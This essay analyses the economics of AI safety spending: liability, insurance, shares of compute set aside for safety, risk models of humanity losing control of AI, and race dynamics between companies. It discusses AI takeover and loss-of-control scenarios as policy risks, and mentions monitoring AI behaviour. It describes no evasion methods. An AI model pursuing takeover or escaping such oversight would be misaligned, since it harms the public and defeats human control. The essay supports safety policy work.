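
A company that had to pay $10 million for every death it caused would have the same reason to prevent deaths as the public does, but it still might not buy the $1 billion safeguard. American courts often judge negligence by a test from a 1947 case, under which a defendant is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The safeguard prevents only $500 million of expected harm a year, so the company could leave it out without being negligent. Even if the company were liable regardless of fault, it would save money by accepting the risk.

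Liability also stops working once damages exceed what the company owns. Anthropic had $131.65 billion in cash and $117.47 billion in liabilities, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Damages for a million deaths would be about 76 times its cash, and existing creditors would also have claims on that money. The victims could try to take the business, but it would probably be worth little after such a disaster. If the disaster would ruin the company even without a lawsuit, the threat of one adds nothing to the $50 million it would already pay for the safeguard.

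Liability is more useful for smaller disasters. A cyberattack might do $5 billion of damage to other people but little to the AI company's own business, so making the company pay the $5 billion would change its incentives a great deal. Liability is useless for extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

Criminal penalties don't depend on a company's assets. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that some people who expect AI to turn out safely, including President Trump, point to civil or criminal liability as a check on companies. She contrasts this with the commercial pressure for speed, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years. An executive may fear prison more than bankruptcy, but prosecutors would have to prove a crime after a disaster that the executive had thought very unlikely.

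Insurance could in principle give the company the right incentive. A policy that covered the full $10 trillion would have a fair premium of $1 billion a year, and the safeguard would reduce it by $500 million, the same as the public benefit. No insurer could honour such a policy, because all the world's reinsurers have less than $1 trillion of capital between them. A policy for $100 billion would have a fair premium of $10 million a year, and the safeguard would save the company only $5 million. Nuclear power has the same problem. American law caps the reactor industry's liability at about $16 billion per accident, while Fukushima cost more than $100 billion.

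Gabriel Weil nevertheless argues for compulsory liability insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Developers who choose their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest, whereas an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. This is a good reason to expect honest estimates of the losses the policy covers. But an insurer whose liability is capped at $100 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $200 billion or $10 trillion.

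Governments could also require estimates of losses that nobody can insure. The US government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. These estimates would make the size of a possible loss harder to ignore, but they would not supply its probability, which matters just as much. Two companies could agree that a disaster would cost $10 trillion and still disagree about whether its yearly chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

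A regulator can act before the disaster, while the company still has money. It can require the safeguard or charge the company each year for the harm it is expected to cause. In the example, the charge would be $1 billion without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The company would have a strong reason to dispute the estimate, because halving the estimated risk would halve the bill. A tax on AI chips, which Jones raises as a possible way to fund safety research, would be easier to collect but would not reward a company for being safer.

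### What safety costs a developer

Safety work takes staff and computing power, weakens products and delays their release, but only part of this appears in a developer's accounts as safety spending. Staff cost more than their salaries if they could have worked on something profitable. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's revenue reached more than $6.6 million per employee in September 2026. That is an average, so moving one engineer to safety would not necessarily lose the company that much, but it shows why moving skilled people is expensive.

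Computing power is a larger expense. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the economist Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. At that rate, giving a tenth to safety would take about $2.2 billion a year.

Safer products can also be slower or less capable. A company may monitor its AI agents more closely, refuse requests that are usually harmless, or give up an efficient design because people can't follow its reasoning. AI Futures Project considers cases in which companies choose algorithms that are ten times less efficient because they are safer. Even if a company spent nothing extra on these measures, its customers would get less for their money.

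Delay is the hardest cost to estimate. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion is about $127 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a company of that size would lose between $760 million and $1.1 billion in sales by holding it back for that long. The lost profit would be smaller, and some customers would buy later. If each life is valued at $10 million, a delay that cost $1 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a million deaths by 1 in 10,000.

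The public also loses from delay. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn against slowing AI lightly, because more advanced systems could speed up economic growth and the discovery of cures. If a new model would save 1,000 lives a year through better medicine, releasing it 90 days late would mean about 250 fewer lives saved, five times as many as the safeguard in the example saves in a year. They add that slowing the riskiest research need not slow innovation as a whole. The company could use the same computers and staff to spread existing AI more widely or to make later research safer.

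### Proposed shares for safety

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That year, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, for research on controlling superintelligent AI. The amount was fixed, so the promised share of OpenAI's total computing power shrank as the company added more. If the total doubled every year, 20% of the first year's supply, set aside for all four years, would be only about 5% of the four-year total. OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of this work in May 2024.

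In AI Futures Project's example, a company would use at least 70% of its total computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it would publish, with some exceptions. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The 70% minimum would let the company keep earning money while its research slows down.

The publication rule is meant to stop companies from relabeling ordinary work as safety, which they could do because much research improves both safety and capability. A company that had to publish the results would gain little by cheating, because its competitors would share the benefit of research it had paid for. The group would begin with a minimum of 5%, low enough to do little harm if a company misused all of it, and raise it to 25% once the rule worked. But the rule could make the safety research less relevant, because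 a company may be unwilling to test its most advanced methods if it has to publish them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, would have companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computers. In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 19% for customers and 4% for research that does not improve capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15% from January 2027 would delay AI's rapid self-improvement by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something stronger.

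Any such cap depends on what auditors count as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than miss real capability research. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but the company would then have no reason to move computers to safety work.

A percentage makes a rule easier to check, but none of these proposals derives its percentage from the risk the money would remove. A company could spend a third of its budget on research that achieves nothing. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the company should instead keep adding safety measures until the next $1 billion would prevent fewer than 100 expected deaths. A minimum share is useful mainly because nobody can yet estimate well how many deaths additional spending would prevent.

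### What companies disclose

Anthropic has published one of the few direct figures on safety work, estimating that it used 6% of the company's research computing. The estimate covers only the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and that the company told investors it plans its computing power as a whole, not by individual workload.

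In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending went to uses other than paying customers, including research, internal use and free users. If all of that 73% counted as research and the July share applied to the whole second quarter, safety computing cost about $240 million that quarter, or 2% of revenue. This rough estimate covers only computing, so total safety spending would also have to include staff and delay.

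The table puts the proposals on a common scale by assuming that 73% of computing power goes to research.

| Proposal or report | Stated share for safety | Approximate share of all computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July estimate | 6% of research computing | 4% |
| OpenAI's 2023 promise | 20% of computing secured so far, over four years | 5%, if the total doubles yearly |
| Bengio, Hinton and others | At least a third of research budgets | 24% |
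| AI Futures Project's minimum | 25% of all computing | 25% |

The last two proposals are almost the same size on this scale, and each is roughly six times what Anthropic reported. Raising safety's share to a third of research computing would cost Anthropic another $1.1 billion a quarter, more than the $974 million operating profit that Huxiu gives for the second quarter. Anthropic could avoid that expense by moving existing computers from capability research to safety, but its models would then improve more slowly.

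Outsiders know less about other companies. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Both figures include some safety work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at companies' publications instead. Publications are a poor guide to spending, because the computing needed for a paper can range from a laptop to thousands of chips.

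Anthropic presents its figure as part of a wider effort to help the public follow AI development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down, and that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor those numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company's prospectus plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus is written to attract investors, so its wording may reflect what investors want more than what the company will do.

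### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Gan asks who should give up the computing power for extra safety research. In his starting case, a company uses 50% of its computers to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% to do safety research. He borrows the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month transition with a 75% chance that humanity permanently loses control.

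Gan calculates the danger in each month as

danger = (danger of using models this capable + danger of each advance × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves all the danger that follows. A year of safety research at the 5% level adds about 1.03, which cuts later danger to 36% of what it would have been. More computing power brings diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

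If the company takes the computing power from customers, models improve on the original schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it takes the computing power from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time to learn before each advance, but the company also uses already dangerous models for longer, and customers wait longer for better ones. Halving the research share delays the end of the period by only about four months, because the company's supply of computers keeps growing.

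The cheaper source of computing power depends on how many of the research computers customers could use after the 18 months of rapid progress. If they could use nearly all of them, finishing late would cost them a lot, so taking computing power from customers now is cheaper. Otherwise, delay would cost little, and research should give up some computing power too. In the baseline, the dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% after the period ends.

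Gan then sets a safety budget by limiting how much service customers may lose. If they lose 11.5% of their service over the 18 months, giving safety a constant 14.8% of computing power lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Giving safety a larger share at the start lowers it to 51%. That share begins at more than a third and falls back to 5% by the middle of the capability scale. Starting high works better because early knowledge reduces all later danger, and computing power is worth less to customers early on, when the models are weaker. If the original risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

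| Service that customers give up | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if research may also be cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% |

These figures assume that customers could use the freed computers afterwards. Even then, when the budget is large, some of the computing power should come from research, because there is little left to take from customers.

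Almost any spending test would require the extra research on these numbers. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic would sell about $69 billion of services in 18 months, and 11.5% of that is $8 billion. If losing control killed a million people, cutting the risk from 75% to 51% would prevent 240,000 expected deaths, a benefit worth $2.4 trillion.

However, Gan assumes without testing this that safety research works. He sets its effectiveness so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which is his reading of a judgement by AI Futures Project. If the research is much less effective, also speeds up capabilities and partly fails on stronger models, a steady plan within the same budget leaves the risk at 98%. He also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continued at full strength, the risk would remain above 99% even with the extra safety research.

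His comparison of the two sources of safety computing is more useful than the exact risks. When the research share is above 64%, capability research is the cheaper source, even if customers could use every freed computer. Anthropic's figure is 73%, which suggests that extra safety computing should come from slowing that research. But the 73% includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be lower.

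### If a rival would build it anyway

A company may argue that an expensive safeguard is pointless because a competitor will build the same system without it. Anthropic makes a version of this argument for being in the industry at all in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. It argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*).

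A rival reduces the value of a safeguard if the safeguard makes customers switch to the rival, but not merely by existing. Suppose two companies of equal size each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people. If one buys a safeguard that halves its risk and keeps all its customers, the safeguard prevents 50 expected deaths a year. If a fifth of its customers move to the rival, and risk is proportional to business, the safeguard prevents 40. It would prevent none only if all of them moved.

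A more dangerous rival changes this result. If the rival's risk is 3 in 10,000, the safeguard does more harm than good once more than a fifth of the customers leave. A company that relies on the rivalry argument therefore has to show how many customers it would lose and how much more dangerous the rival is.

The argument is strongest if the rival would cause the same disaster soon afterwards. Nobody can be certain about a competitor's future accident, but suppose it would definitely happen a year later, and the victims would otherwise have lived another 40 years. The safeguard would give them one more year of life instead of 40, and its benefit would fall from $500 million to about $12.5 million.

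British law offers little support for refusing a safeguard because it would lose customers to a less careful rival. HSE ignores a company's finances and the viability of its project, so it would probably ignore those losses too. American courts have also refused to accept common industry practice as an excuse for a missing precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them.

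The law does sometimes consider what would have happened anyway. In another 1932 case, *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's wire and was electrocuted. New Hampshire's highest court held that the company would owe much less if the fall would have killed him anyway. But the boy was already falling, whereas an AI company would be asking to pay less because a rival might have an accident later.

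The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar moral problem in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. Someone who judges actions only by their results would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's special responsibility for his own actions.

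Even if George should take the job, he has an excuse only as long as he works more slowly than the other chemist would. Similarly, an AI company that joins the race because it is more careful than its rivals weakens its reason for taking part each time it drops a safeguard to keep up. The rivalry argument may justify building a dangerous system, but only with better protection than its rivals would use.

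### Rules that apply to every company

A rule requiring every company to buy the safeguard lowers the cost to each one, because customers can't avoid the safeguard by switching companies. Suppose running the safeguard accounts for $600 million of its $1 billion cost, and the other $400 million is profit lost to rivals. The rivals gain that $400 million, so it isn't a loss to society. Under the rule, each company pays only the $600 million. That is more than the $500 million benefit at $10 million per life, but less than the $710 million benefit at the US Department of Transportation's higher value.

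AI companies could benefit from slowing down together. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and all lose everything if any of them causes a catastrophe. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they choose a common pace to maximise their combined gains, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. This calculation excludes effects on anyone outside the companies, so the slower pace would be in the companies' interest even if they did not care about the public.

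One company that slows down alone lowers the risk much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring each company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6%. In this model, the companies' shared pace therefore affects the risk much more than their safety budgets do.

Gan chose a strength of competition that would make companies put half of their computing power into research, as they do in his starting case, rather than measuring how strongly they want to finish first. Competition therefore accounts for whatever his other assumptions can't explain. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of competition produces the assumed pace. The model is good evidence for how a race can defeat a voluntary slowdown, but weak evidence for the exact number of months.

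Existing joint promises do not limit how fast companies develop AI. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised to adopt safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains no penalties. Gan expects the accord to leave the race unchanged, since each company would still gain as much from going faster.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed work on shared measures and published his company's figures. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities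 for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company might therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

American rules would not bind Chinese developers but could still slow them down. AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If so, a safeguard would shift less work to foreign rivals than its opponents expect. An American regulator would still have to estimate how much work would move abroad and how dangerous that work would be.
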